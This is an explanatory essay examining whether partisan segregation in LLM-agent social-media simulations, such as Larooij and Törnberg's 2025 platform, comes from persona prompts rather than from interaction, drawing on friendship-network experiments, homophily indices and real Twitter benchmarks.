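# Demographic persona prompts as a confound in language-model simulations of social-network polarisation

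## How language-model social networks are built, and what a persona puts into them

In generative social simulation, a language model produces the words and choices of every member of an artificial society. Researchers write a short description of a person for each member, place a few hundred members on an imitation of a platform such as Twitter, and study the network that forms. Several of these networks have split along party lines, with simulated Democrats following Democrats and simulated Republicans following Republicans. The members' instructions give them a political identity, and the members also read and answer one another's posts. Either could divide the network on its own, so a split does not by itself show an effect of social media.

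The method descends from agent-based modelling, in which many simulated individuals, called agents, follow rules and a collective pattern results. In a simple model of opinion, each agent might hold a number between −1 and 1 and move a tenth of the way towards any neighbour whose number is close to its own. Over time, the population may settle into one camp or several. The modeller chooses how far agents move and what counts as "close", so she can change either and see whether the camps survive. Such agents cannot talk. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) proposed to fill that gap by keeping the agents and the platform but having a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, make the decisions.

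In older models, homophily, the tendency of ties to join similar agents more often than chance would, was a parameter with a known value. Newer models replace that parameter with a sentence, and the language model infers how much weight to give it relative to all the others, as Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) point out in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*. Homophily is in effect still a parameter, but nobody sets its value or knows it before the run.

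Later platforms build on an early example from 2023, in which Törnberg and colleagues modelled 500 agents on Twitter users among the respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies (ANES), a large national survey of political attitudes. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote the agents' posts, likes and comments for roughly one day in July 2020. Before the run, the researchers assigned each agent 30 others to follow. They made the probability of a tie between agents i and j proportional to 1 − |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|ᴴ, where P is an agent's partisan position and H sets the strength of homophily. They used a feed of followed accounts to imitate an echo chamber, a part of a network in which agents are connected mostly to others who share their views. The feed produced almost no contact between the parties (about 6% of partisan comments crossed party lines), but the way the network was built had largely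 guaranteed this result.

The other two feeds are more informative. When agents saw popular posts from everyone, only 15% of comments crossed party lines, and much more of this separation came from the agents' own choices. A "bridging" feed, which ranked posts by likes from the opposite party, raised the figure to about two thirds. All three runs used the same personas, so the persona text alone does not determine the outcome. The comment prompt also pushed agents to take sides by asking them to reply to a post they would react to emotionally and by allowing sarcasm, swearing and personal attacks.

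### One simulated turn

Later platforms let the agents build the network themselves. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), the simulated users sorted themselves sharply by party. Michailidis and colleagues reuse that simulation's loop, in which a turn runs roughly as follows.

The program picks an agent and starts the prompt with that agent's persona, a description of the agent that other agents never see and that stays the same in every call. The prompt then shows a feed of ten posts. In the basic version, five come from accounts the agent follows and five are popular posts from accounts it does not. The model chooses whether to repost one of the ten, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. After a repost, a second call shows the follower count and public biography of the post's author, and the model chooses whether to follow that account. The model wrote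 this biography earlier by condensing the author's persona to at most 140 characters. Following the account adds a tie to the network and allows its posts to appear in the followed half of the agent's feed. The program then picks another agent and repeats the process for thousands of steps.

The persona can affect whom an agent connects with at two points, when the agent reposts and when it follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed is evenly divided, that an agent reposts its own side three times as often as the other, and that after a repost it is also three times as likely to follow an author from its own side. These two moderate preferences multiply, so new ties would favour its own side nine to one. This would happen on the first turn, before the agents had influenced one another.

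Once an agent starts following accounts, their posts fill half its feed. Each new tie to an account on its own side therefore shows it more posts from that side, which tilts its later choices further even if its preferences don't change. This drift is part of the interaction dynamics, the changes that arise because agents see and respond to each other's posts, ties and opinions over time. Both the agents' preferences and these dynamics shape the finished network, and you can't tell from its shape alone how much each contributed.

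### From a survey record to a persona

Consider an invented respondent. She is 52, married, Protestant and from Ohio. She finished high school, likes gardening, calls herself slightly conservative, names the economy as the country's most important problem, and voted for Donald Trump in 2020. On the survey's feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), she gives the Republican Party 70, the Democratic Party 9, Trump 85 and Joe Biden 10. Michailidis and colleagues, in line with the earlier platforms, put everyone with a rating of 10 or less on a "hate" list and everyone with 90 or more on a "love" list. Under rules of that kind her record would come out more or less like this:

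> You are female. You are married. Age: 52. You are from Ohio. You are Protestant. Education: High school. You voted for Donald Trump in 2020. You are a strong Republican. You hate Democrats and Joe Biden. You consider yourself slightly conservative. You think the most important problem facing the country is the economy. Your occupation is school secretary. You like gardening, country music and church suppers.

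The persona describes her scores of 9 and 10 as hatred, but a score of 11 would have produced no line. Her warmth towards Trump was left out because it fell just short of the upper threshold, so the text includes only hostile feelings. The job, the country music and the church suppers are not in her record. The language model made them up, as the published methods ask it to. Larooij and Törnberg have the model infer an occupation and detailed hobbies, while the 2023 prompt of Törnberg and colleagues requested "plausible" further traits and listed specific political opinions among the examples.

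The record also does not show how much any of this matters to her. Survey respondents take a position on every item, even ones they never think about, and Michailidis and colleagues argue that a persona turns each answer into a description that is always in effect. Törnberg and colleagues partly addressed this in the 2023 platform. For respondents who never discussed politics on social media, they left out the political attributes and wrote about hobbies instead.

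A persona can contain three kinds of content. The first is real differences between people, such as age, state, religion and vote. People in real networks also tend to connect with others who share these traits, so a simulation is working as intended if its Ohio Protestants follow one another at about the rate that real ones do.

Some personas also contain instructions to discriminate. Language models tend to produce text consistent with their prompt, so "You hate Democrats" works as an order at every repost and follow decision. A network that segregates under such orders mostly repeats its input. The line does rest on a real rating, and a woman who gives a party 9 out of 100 does dislike it. The artefact is the hostility beyond what that rating supports. She rated the party once, on a questionnaire, and nothing in the record shows that she would turn away a fellow gardener who votes Democratic.

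Finally, a persona can introduce stereotype content, meaning traits and attitudes that the model attaches to a label beyond what the persona states. *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) notes earlier findings that models write stereotyped descriptions of people from their demographics. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives a likely reason: patterns that are over-represented in the training text become over-represented in the output. Some of this content is visible in the text, like the church suppers, but some is not. "You voted for Donald Trump in 2020" is a plain fact about the respondent, but the model may infer a whole political temperament from it, which a researcher cannot delete because it isn't written in the prompt.

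Only the instructions and the stereotypes could produce an artefact, because only they can add partisanship that the survey respondents do not have. They act as a confound, a factor other than the one under study that could produce the same result. The causal question is how the network would have turned out with the same platform, news and people but without the added partisanship.

Let Y(p, i) be the segregation of the network when the personas hold content p and interaction i is on or off. A single run with full personas gives only Y(full, on). The effect of the suspect lines is Y(full, on) − Y(reduced, on). The effect of interaction is Y(full, on) − Y(full, off), where "off" means that agents choose whom to follow without having seen anything another agent did. These two effects need not be additive, since a hostile persona may have little effect until the agent sees something in its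 feed that provokes hostility.

### Kinds of polarisation, and an index for one of them

"Polarisation" covers at least three outcomes in this literature. Segregated ties are a property of the network, in which people follow their own side. Affective polarisation is warmth towards one's own party combined with dislike of the other, usually measured as the difference between the two parties' thermometer ratings (70 − 9 = 61 for the Ohio respondent). Opinion polarisation occurs when opinions move towards opposed positions over time.

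Segregation, partisan dislike and opinion polarisation can occur separately. A network may segregate without any dislike because people follow their neighbours and neighbours vote alike. *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media* (Mosleh, Martel and Rand, 2024) reports a survey experiment with 990 Americans in which people with more polarised positions on issues were less willing to follow back accounts from the other party. So, to a lesser extent, were people who disliked that party. Liking one's own party predicted following back accounts from that party, but did not predict whether people followed back accounts from the other. The ANES-based platforms described above can show segregation but not opinion polarisation in the strict sense, because each call repeats the persona word for word, so an agent that starts "slightly conservative" ends slightly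 conservative.

The common measure of segregation is the E-I index. Let E be the number of ties between groups and I the number within groups:

EI = (E − I) / (E + I)

The index runs from −1, when every tie stays inside a group, to +1, when every tie crosses between groups. The share of ties that cross is (1 + EI)/2, so the average of −0.84 that Larooij and Törnberg report for their simulated follow network means that 8% of partisan ties cross.

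The E-I index's neutral value depends on group sizes. If one group makes up a share w of a large population and ties form at random, a share 2w(1 − w) of them will cross between groups. With two equal groups that is 50%, and the index is 0. With an 80/20 split it is 32%, and the index is −0.36 even though nobody has a preference. Chang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the observed share of cross-group ties by the share expected at random, so values below 1 indicate homophily whatever the group sizes. The platform studies still usually use the E-I index, whose values can be safely compared only between populations with a similar party balance.

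### What real networks look like

The benchmark that simulation papers quote most loosely comes from Halberstam and Knight (2016), *Homophily, group size, and the diffusion of political information in social networks*. They collected the 2.2 million Twitter users who followed at least one candidate for the US House of Representatives in 2012, and classified each user as liberal or conservative by which party's candidates the user followed more. Within this network, 33% of the accounts that liberals follow are conservative, and 20% of the accounts that conservatives follow are liberal. Michailidis and colleagues instead describe these widely cited figures as the share of liberal users who follow conservatives and the share of conservative users who follow liberals. That would mean two thirds of liberals follow no conservatives, when in fact a third of a typical liberal's political contacts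 are conservative. The figures are therefore not comparable with the percentage of simulated agents who say they would follow an opponent.

The gap between 33% and 20% is weak evidence that liberals are more open, because most of it reflects group size. Conservatives made up 64% of the sample, so a liberal who followed people at random would have had 64% conservative contacts, while a conservative would have had 36% liberal ones. Relative to chance, liberals formed about 51% of the expected cross-party ties and conservatives about 56%. Halberstam and Knight also report that liberals followed 58.6 accounts on average, 40.4 of them liberal, and conservatives followed 68.5, 57.8 of them conservative. These counts reverse the order, giving roughly 49% for liberals and 43% for conservatives. Weighted by group size, they put the overall share of cross-party ties at about 21%.

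That is very close to a figure from a quite different population. *The national network of US state legislators on Twitter* (Gopal, Kim and colleagues, 2024) mapped 159,346 follow ties among 4,108 state legislators in the summer of 2020 and found that 21.5% crossed party lines. It also mapped mentions and retweets.

| Network | Ties that cross | E-I index | Crossing at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, users who follow candidates (Halberstam and Knight) | about 21% | about −0.59 | 46% |
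| Follows, state legislators (Gopal and colleagues) | 21.5% | −0.57 | 50% |
| Mentions, state legislators | 23.0% | −0.54 | 50% |
| Retweets, state legislators | 9.5% | −0.81 | 50% |

Legislators follow and mention opponents far more readily than they retweet them. The retweet row matters because, in the simulated turn, an agent can follow an author only after reposting that author, so a simulated follow is partly an endorsement. An index of −0.84 looks greatly exaggerated when compared with real follows, but almost ordinary when compared with real retweets. Which comparison is fair depends on this platform rule, which is unrelated to personas.

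Geography also complicates the legislators' figure. Only 6.4% of their follow ties cross state lines, and in a legislature where one party holds most of the seats, even a member who ignored party would mostly follow that party's members. A random baseline of 50% therefore overstates how much cross-party mixing was possible. In Gopal and colleagues' statistical model, which accounts for state, legislative chamber, gender and race, sharing a party still multiplied the odds of a follow roughly fourfold within a state and tenfold between states.

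Observed ties don't show how much of the sorting is due to party itself, because co-partisans also tend to share age, region and interests, and recommendation algorithms may introduce them to one another. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, avoided this problem by assigning party at random. They built bot accounts that looked human and differed only in which party they favoured and how strongly, had them follow 842 Twitter users, and counted who followed back. Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back a co-partisan, a difference of about 9 percentage points. If people met equal numbers from each side and chose at that ratio, about a quarter of their ties would cross party lines, giving an index of about −0.5, which is close to that of observed follow networks.

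The experiment found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, and later authors cite it as evidence that the preference is symmetric, but the estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to +10 points, compared with a main effect of 9 points. It is this wide because Twitter blocked the accounts after two days and the researchers reached 842 users instead of the planned 6,000.

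The 2024 field experiment by Mosleh and colleagues reached 3,013 users and added politically neutral accounts to separate attraction to co-partisans from aversion to opponents. Users favoured co-partisans over neutral accounts about as much as they favoured neutral accounts over opponents, so attraction and aversion were about equally strong. The preference was much weaker when an account openly identified itself as a bot, so users wanted social connection as well as agreeable content. Real people do discriminate by party, and a persona that produced no partisan preference would also be wrong, because it would understate this preference.

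All of these samples leave out people who are less engaged in politics. Halberstam and Knight exclude users who follow no candidates or who follow both parties' candidates equally, and they warn that their homophily figures may be an upper bound for Twitter at large. Gopal and colleagues cover only the 56% of state legislators who were active on Twitter, among whom Democrats are over-represented. Both field experiments drew on users who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC. By contrast, most of the simulated agents that Törnberg and colleagues drew from the ANES belonged to no party and never discussed politics on social media. If a network of such agents matched the benchmarks exactly, it would have ordinary citizens behaving like the politically engaged.

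## Friendship networks generated from demographic labels without interaction

A researcher can isolate the effect of personas by asking a language model who would befriend whom, without simulating a platform. Chang and colleagues did this with 50 invented Americans, each described only by gender, age, race or ethnicity, religion and political party. A typical entry reads "Man, age 48, Hispanic, Protestant, Democrat". The entries don't include feelings about either party or, in the main experiments, hobbies. Because the agents never post or reply, a political split can come only from how the model interprets the labels and how the prompt frames the question.

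Chang and colleagues tested an earlier generation of models. They released the work in 2024 and published it in conference proceedings in June 2025. Their main figures come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose networks most closely resembled real ones. They repeated the central test on GPT-4o, two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of Google's Gemma 2.

The labels were drawn from US population statistics in a way that kept the links between race, religion and party. The sample had 26 Republicans, 24 Democrats and no Independents, and everyone's party was visible. This made party easier to act on than it is in ordinary life, where people who meet at work or as neighbours may not learn each other's politics for years.

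### Three prompts and one ratio

The Global prompt gives the model all 50 personas at once and asks for a list of friendship pairs. The Local prompt has the model take on each persona in turn, shows it the other 49 and asks which it will befriend. Two personas are tied if either chose the other. The Sequential prompt is the same as Local but also states how many friends each candidate has so far. The researchers generated 30 networks with each prompt, reshuffling the order of the personas every time.

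Global produced sparse, fragmented networks. Local and Sequential produced networks that came close to eight real friendship networks, including ones among physicians, prisoners and students, in density, clustering and the proportion of people connected. Someone who checked only those properties would have accepted the generated networks as realistic.

For homophily, Chang and colleagues use their ratio that corrects for group sizes:

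H = (observed share of cross-group ties) / (expected share of cross-group ties)

A ratio of 1 means no preference and 0 means complete segregation. With 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats, about 51% of random ties would cross party lines, so Local's ratio of 0.180 means about 9% of its ties crossed party lines.

| Network | Cross-party ratio | Ties that cross | E-I index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.180 | 9% | −0.82 |
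| Sequential, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.340 | 17% | −0.65 |
| Sequential, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B | about 0 | about 0% | about −1 |
| Real Twitter follows, as Chang and colleagues compute them | 0.528 | 24% | −0.51 |

The Twitter row uses Halberstam and Knight's data and may slightly understate party homophily among real users, since the overall share of about 21% from the same data would make the ratio roughly 0.45. Compared with that ratio, GPT-3.5 Turbo's Sequential networks exaggerate party homophily moderately, while its Local networks exaggerate it by a factor of more than two.

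Twitter is a lenient benchmark, though, because the prompt asked for friends. Chang and colleagues also report an isolation index, the share of conservatives among conservatives' contacts minus their share among liberals' contacts. It was 0.729 for Local and 0.530 for Sequential, compared with 0.403 on Twitter. Even the Sequential value is well above those for offline relationships in American survey data, which are 0.303 among people whom respondents trust and 0.168 at work.

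Local's E-I index of −0.82 almost equals the −0.84 that Larooij and Törnberg report for their platform, where agents read and repost for thousands of steps. The populations, models and rules differ, so the closeness is partly coincidence. Still, a language model can evidently segregate a network to that degree before any agent posts.

Local is also the stricter no-interaction baseline, because its agents choose friends without seeing anything another agent did. Sequential shows agents friend counts, which carry some information about earlier choices, and its networks are less segregated. This is probably because popularity gives the model a reason to choose someone regardless of party. Information about other agents therefore does not necessarily make a network more segregated.

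With GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, the Sequential prompt produced no cross-party ties, and the networks often split into a Republican half and a Democratic half. Both models chose far more friends than real people have, so a shortage of friendships does not explain this. When the researchers told each persona how many friends to pick, five on average, the networks still often split. Adding "Pay attention to all demographics" to GPT-4o's instructions made no significant difference. The paper's headline figures come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sorted friendships by party less strongly than any of the other five models.

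### Whether party itself drives the choices

In the US population, party correlates with race, religion and gender, so a model that matched people by race alone would still produce some party homophily. Chang and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the labels among the personas. The numbers of Democrats, Protestants, women and so on stayed the same, but a persona's party no longer predicted its other labels. Party homophily was still by far the strongest kind.

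Reducing each persona to a single label raised homophily for every label, and homophily was highest when that label was party. When personas had two labels, party and one other, ties always followed party more closely than the other label. The rise under single labels suggests that sparse descriptions account for some of the exaggeration, since a model given only a person's party has no other information to use when assigning ties.

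Chang and colleagues also had the model give a short reason for each friend it picked, and used GPT-4o to sort the reasons by the labels they mentioned. Party was mentioned in 86.7% of the reasons, religion in 43.0%, age in 21.8%, race or ethnicity in 12.1% and gender in 7.3%. These results are consistent with the shuffling test, which is better evidence because models' explanations of their own choices are often unreliable, as the researchers acknowledge.

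The other labels still matter because they seem to change how partisan the model infers a persona to be. In the Sequential networks, a white, unreligious Democratic woman of 75 had 91% Democratic friends on average, while a white, Protestant Democratic woman of 38 had 72%. Neither description includes how much politics matters to her. Some of the gap may reflect who else was available, since personas close in age to the older woman were mostly Democrats, while those close in age to the younger woman were mostly Republicans. But there were about as many Democrats among the Protestants as among the unreligious, so a difference due to religion would have to come from the model's stereotyped associations, which aren't written in the persona descriptions.

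### Hobbies that restate the party

Richer persona descriptions did not reduce party homophily. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe each persona's interests in 8 to 12 words and added the result to the labels. Homophily by party, gender and age rose slightly, while homophily by race and religion weakened.

The interests themselves explain why. The researchers had the model write them for 1,000 personas and counted:

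| Interest | Democratic personas | Republican personas |
|---|---|---|
| Social justice | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| Progressive policies | 18.6% | 0% |
| Conservative politics | 0% | 41.6% |
| Church activities | 13.2% | 32.1% |
| Gardening | 16.4% | 23.2% |

The model generated the interests from the five labels alone, so they added no independent information about the person. They mostly restated the person's party, as with "conservative politics." Gardening is a more useful interest because both sides share it, which gives a Republican and a Democrat something in common. When the researchers removed the labels and left only the interests, homophily fell for every characteristic, but it remained far higher for party than for the rest. Deleting the word "Republican" from a persona therefore helps little if a model has already used that word to generate the interests.

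The test covers only detail that a model invents from the labels, so it does not show that detail is useless. Interests taken from real people would add facts that the labels do not determine, and people in different parties would share some of them. Personas built from ANES records fall in between because they mix survey answers with invented hobbies.

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) offer a way to measure how much a label dominates a text. They had GPT-4 write online-forum comments for 15 personas, among them "conservative person", "80-year-old person" and plain "person", on 30 pairs of topics. Each pair had a general topic, such as abortion, and a specific one, such as whether abortion should be legal. They collected 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic.

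A classifier first tries to tell a persona's comments from those of the plain "person". If it does no better than chance, the persona has no distinct voice and cannot be a caricature. The next step places the comments between two extremes: what the persona writes when the prompt names no topic, and what the plain "person" writes about the topic. The researchers turn all the texts into vectors, draw an axis from the topic's typical words to the persona's typical words, and compute

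exaggeration = (s − s_topic) / (s_persona − s_topic)

Here s is the average similarity of the comments to that axis, and the other two terms are the same average for the two extremes. A score near 0 means the comments read like anyone's remarks on the subject, and a score near 1 means they read like the persona describing itself with no subject.

The classifier beat chance for every persona. "Conservative person" was among the five most exaggerated of the 15, both in forum comments and in a second test with interview questions. Exaggeration was greatest on general, uncontroversial topics such as health, and the gap between these and controversial topics was widest for the liberal and conservative personas. Politics similarly appeared in the descriptions of hobbies, where it was unnecessary. Part of the difference between topics may come from the measure, since political words are as much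 a part of the topic of abortion as of the persona.

Cheng and colleagues compare GPT-4 outputs with other GPT-4 outputs, so their scores cannot show whether real conservatives write this way or whether later models do. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for building agent simulations, reproduced the measurements, but on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.

### The same labels in a survey

Survey data provide the missing comparison with people. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the ANES feeling thermometers in the persona of each of 7,530 people who had taken the survey in 2016 or 2020. Each persona included the person's demographics, party, ideology and interest in politics, but not their thermometer ratings. Among partisans, the real respondents rated their own party about 55 points above the other on average, and the personas about 60. The personas exaggerated this average gap modestly but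 understated its spread much more, with a standard deviation of 16 points compared with 31 for the real respondents.

For friendship networks, the personas' narrower spread of ratings may matter more than the five extra points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about one real partisan in six would have a gap below 24 points, compared with roughly one persona in eighty. These lukewarm partisans would presumably befriend the other side most easily, and the simulated population has very few of them. Leaving politics out of the persona made the answers about parties and ideological groups much less accurate, so it did not solve the problem.

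Later models show related faults. Michailidis and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini agents full personas, which included statements of love and hate, and found that the agents reported a wider gap than in the survey even before they interacted. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) tested Gemini and GPT-5-mini on 15 survey outcomes. On 14 of them, each model's answers were more concentrated on a single option than people's were. On one item, 33% of the human respondents called themselves "quite interested", compared with 80% of Gemini's personas and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. The outcomes do not measure partisanship directly, but the results suggest that newer models still understate the differences between people.

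### Too little sorting by race and religion

A model might simply exaggerate every kind of homophily. The friendship networks indicate otherwise:

| Label | Local | Sequential | Real networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.17 to 0.44 |
| Religion | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| Gender | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 to 1.04 |

These are cross-group ratios, so lower numbers mean stronger sorting. The real values are only a rough guide, because they come from sources as different as MySpace and a national survey about confidants, and some date from 1985. Even so, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratios for race are far above the real range, which means it sorted friendships only weakly by race, whereas Americans sort theirs strongly. Chang and colleagues suggest that safety training may have steered the models away from using race and religion, though they did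 not test this.

The imbalance changes how a simulated network becomes segregated. Real friendships divide by party partly because they divide by race, religion and place, which are correlated with party. The model assigns friendships by party directly. A simulated network could therefore have a realistic share of cross-party ties for the wrong reason, and the simulation would then give the wrong result for any change that brought people of different races or religions together.

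### Repetitions in 2026

Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, repeated the experiment on three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. They generated 192 networks among 50 personas, again 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats, and varied the prompt, its language and the country it mentioned. Their "sequential" prompt is close to Chang and colleagues' Local, while their "local" prompt shows each persona a dozen of the others, chosen at random. Party was the strongest influence on ties in most conditions under three of the four prompts.

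Kilaru and colleagues report same-group ratios, in which higher values mean more homophily. With the setting fixed to the United States, the ratio for party stayed between 1.57 and 1.79 whether the prompt was in English, Spanish, Hindi or Japanese. For this set of personas, between 23% and 12% of ties therefore crossed party lines, which gives cross-group ratios of about 0.45 to 0.24. GPT-4.1 sorted by party somewhat less than GPT-3.5 Turbo and far less than GPT-4o, which split the network completely by party. Kilaru and colleagues describe the homophily as higher than on real platforms, but the low end of their range is about equal to the lower estimate for Twitter.

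They also conclude that age replaces party as the leading influence when the model builds the whole network at once, with a ratio of 1.82 for age and 1.61 for party. That comparison is weak, as they partly concede, because the highest possible ratio depends on the number and size of the groups. The maximum is about 2.04 for party, and would be about 3 for age if age fell into three equal bands. In that case, the cross-group ratios would be roughly 0.6 for age and 0.41 for party, which would make party the stronger influence again.

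Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, using 100 personas based on real ANES respondents. These respondents had reported how many of their friends or family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Each persona listed the respondent's demographics and 2020 vote. Five open-weight models, all from 2024, chose each persona's friends from among the others, and the researchers compared the party mix of those friends with the mix the respondent had reported.

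The errors differed by model. Qwen2.5 72B and both sizes of Llama 3.1 gave Democrats and Republicans too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. Llama 3.1 70B had the largest errors, at more than a point on the five-point scale. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B instead gave almost everyone, including Republicans, too few Republican friends. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the effect of a party label by subtracting the same amount from every simulation.

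Converting to the five-point scale inflates the separation somewhat by pushing small shares down and large shares up. Tonin and colleagues divided the scale into equal fifths, so a persona with one Republican among ten friends scores the same as a respondent who answered "none", and one with nine Democrats in ten scores the same as "all". The conversion cannot explain the whole pattern, because all five models went through it and two of them erred differently.

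Their most useful result for interpreting simulations is that the form of the question can change how strongly personas sort by vote. In one version, the model judged one potential friend at a time and answered yes or no. In others, it chose friends from lists of up to 50. The researchers counted only mutual choices and measured sorting with an assortativity coefficient, which is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when every tie joins people who voted alike. When Llama 3.1 70B judged potential friends one at a time, it accepted nearly everyone. Its personas had more than 80 friends out of a possible 99, and the coefficient was below 0.1. When it chose from lists of 50, the same personas had about nine friends each, and the coefficient was about 0.94.

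The order of the labels also affected the results. With the same people and the same facts about them, moving the vote from the end of the description to the beginning raised Llama 3.1 8B's coefficient from 0.80 to 0.92 with lists of 25, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.22 when the model judged candidates one by one.

Llama 3.1 70B therefore befriends a political opponent when no one else is available, but passes over opponents when it has a choice. If other models behave the same way, the persona's party would influence whom an agent reposts more than whom it follows on Larooij and Törnberg's platform, because an agent chooses from ten posts when reposting but judges a single author when deciding whether to follow.

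## The 2025 platform simulation that split by party

Larooij and Törnberg tested whether popular proposals for repairing social media would work. They built a platform with very few features, let 500 agents use it, and then changed one feature at a time. The agents divided by party in every version. The researchers concluded that division on social media in general may come from the basic design of platforms, in which case better algorithms would do little to reduce it.

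### The platform and its agents

The personas come from the 2020 ANES, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini makes the agents' choices. A run lasts 10,000 steps, with one agent acting in each, so an agent gets about 20 turns. On each turn, it sees five posts from accounts it follows and five popular posts. Reposts make accounts visible to more agents, because an agent sees what the accounts it follows have reposted. Agents cannot unfollow anyone.

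The personas cover much more than party. Michailidis and colleagues, who reuse the platform, build theirs from about fifteen kinds of survey answer, including income, race, sexual orientation and favourite television programmes. Their printed example is a 32-year-old data analyst from California who considers herself "slightly liberal". The prompt also describes her as a strong Democrat who loves Joe Biden, scientists and journalists, and hates Donald Trump, the National Rifle Association and Christian fundamentalists. Her mild ideology and her hatreds come from different survey questions, and the prompt does not indicate which should count for more when she decides whom to follow.

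Even "strong Democrat" may not be the respondent's own description. For the 2023 platform, Törnberg and colleagues derived that label from the gap between a respondent's ratings of the two parties. They had a good reason, since many people who call themselves independent lean heavily to one side. But a respondent's persona could then include a party label that the respondent had declined.

Agents never see each other's personas, but an agent's public biography and comments on headlines can still reveal its politics.

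### The base runs

Larooij and Törnberg ran the basic version five times. The E-I index averaged −0.84, so about 8% of ties between partisans crossed party lines. They report two other patterns that people often blame on social media: a few accounts collected most of the followers, and strong partisans had slightly more followers than moderates.

They measured the concentration of followers with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If agent i has xᵢ followers, n is the number of agents and x̄ is the average number of followers, then

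G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The Gini coefficient averages the difference in followers over all pairs of agents and scales it by the mean. It is 0 when all agents have the same number of followers and approaches 1 when one agent has them all. The base runs averaged 0.83, the same value as a network in which 17% of the agents share all the followers equally and the rest have none. If agents followed one another at random, chance alone would produce a Gini of about 0.25 with an average of five followers each and about 0.52 with an average of one. The simulated inequality is well above that, unless the network was extremely sparse.

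The advantage of strong partisans was much weaker. The correlation between partisanship and follower count was 0.11, so partisanship accounts for about 1% of the variation in followers. In a single run with 500 agents, a correlation of this size has a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.20. Larooij and Törnberg call the effect modest.

### Six changes to the platform

| Intervention | What changes | Part of the simulation |
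|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Agents see the newest posts, whatever their popularity | Feed |
| Dampened dominant voices | Heavily reposted posts become less visible | Feed |
| Boosted out-party posts | The half of the feed from unfollowed accounts favours the other party | Feed |
| Bridging | The feed favours posts with constructive wording | Feed |
| Hidden statistics | Agents no longer see follower and repost counts | Display |
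| Hidden biographies | Agents no longer see the author's biography | Display |

Bridging reduced the split to an index of −0.74, which means that about 13% of ties crossed party lines instead of 8%. That is still well below the roughly 21% in real follow networks. Bridging also made attention more unequal. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly than any other change, but it increased the advantage of partisan accounts.

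Boosting posts from the other party barely affected the split, which is odd if agents have only a moderate preference for their own side. Suppose the parties are equally large and popular posts in the basic version come evenly from both. If 92% of posts from followed accounts are from the agent's own side, matching the share of ties, then about 71% of the whole feed is from that side. To form ties that are 92% own-side from that feed, agents would have to favour their own side by nearly five to one. If the popular half of the feed were instead filled with the other party's posts and the preference stayed the same, about 27% of ties should end up crossing party lines. That would be an index of −0.46, which is more mixing than real Twitter has.

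Nothing like that happened, so a fixed five-to-one preference is probably the wrong description. An agent reposts at most one of ten posts. As long as the half of its feed from accounts it follows includes a few posts from its own side, it can keep choosing those, however many opponents' posts fill the other half. Llama 3.1 70B behaved similarly in the friendship experiments, where it accepted opponents one at a time but passed over them when choosing from a list.

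Hiding the biographies also changed little, but this isn't evidence that personas don't matter, because it removes only what an agent reads about other people. The agent's own persona, including its loves and hatreds, stays at the top of its prompt. The agent also picks out a post before the biography would appear, and the comment in that post may well reveal the author's politics. Michailidis and colleagues got a similar result when they removed partisan statements from the biographies alone.

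Larooij and Törnberg also asked the agents for their motives. The agents often mentioned follower counts as a sign of influence. Without the counts, they filtered less by status, but their partisan preferences persisted.

### From a minimal platform to platform architecture

The simulated platform has no recommendation system that learns from users and nothing that optimises for engagement, yet partisan clusters, unequal attention and an advantage for partisans all appeared. Elaborate algorithms therefore cannot be necessary for these outcomes, at least among these agents. Six changes to the feed and the display did not remove them either. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the cause may be the way reposting and following reinforce each other. People repost what provokes them, reposts determine who becomes visible, and visible accounts gain followers, whose feeds then change. Any platform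 with reposts and follows has this loop, so they suggest that real reform would mean rethinking it.

The first step is mostly correct. The basic feed does contain a simple algorithm, because half of its posts are selected for popularity. But the agents also split under the chronological feed, which ignores popularity.

Showing that the algorithm isn't needed doesn't establish that the architecture is responsible. The split could still come from the loop or from the agents, because Larooij and Törnberg varied only the feed and the display, not the content of the personas. If a persona in effect orders an agent to avoid the other party, the agent will do so under a chronological feed, under a bridging feed, and with or without biographies. A split written into the personas would survive all six interventions, just as one produced by the loop would, so the split's survival doesn't favour either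 explanation.

In the earlier notation, every run of the study is a version of Y(full, on). Testing the architectural claim requires comparing these runs with Y(full, off), the segregation that the same agents would produce without seeing one another's behaviour. Chang and colleagues' Local networks suggest that this value could be close to −0.84, but nobody can tell from the study's runs.

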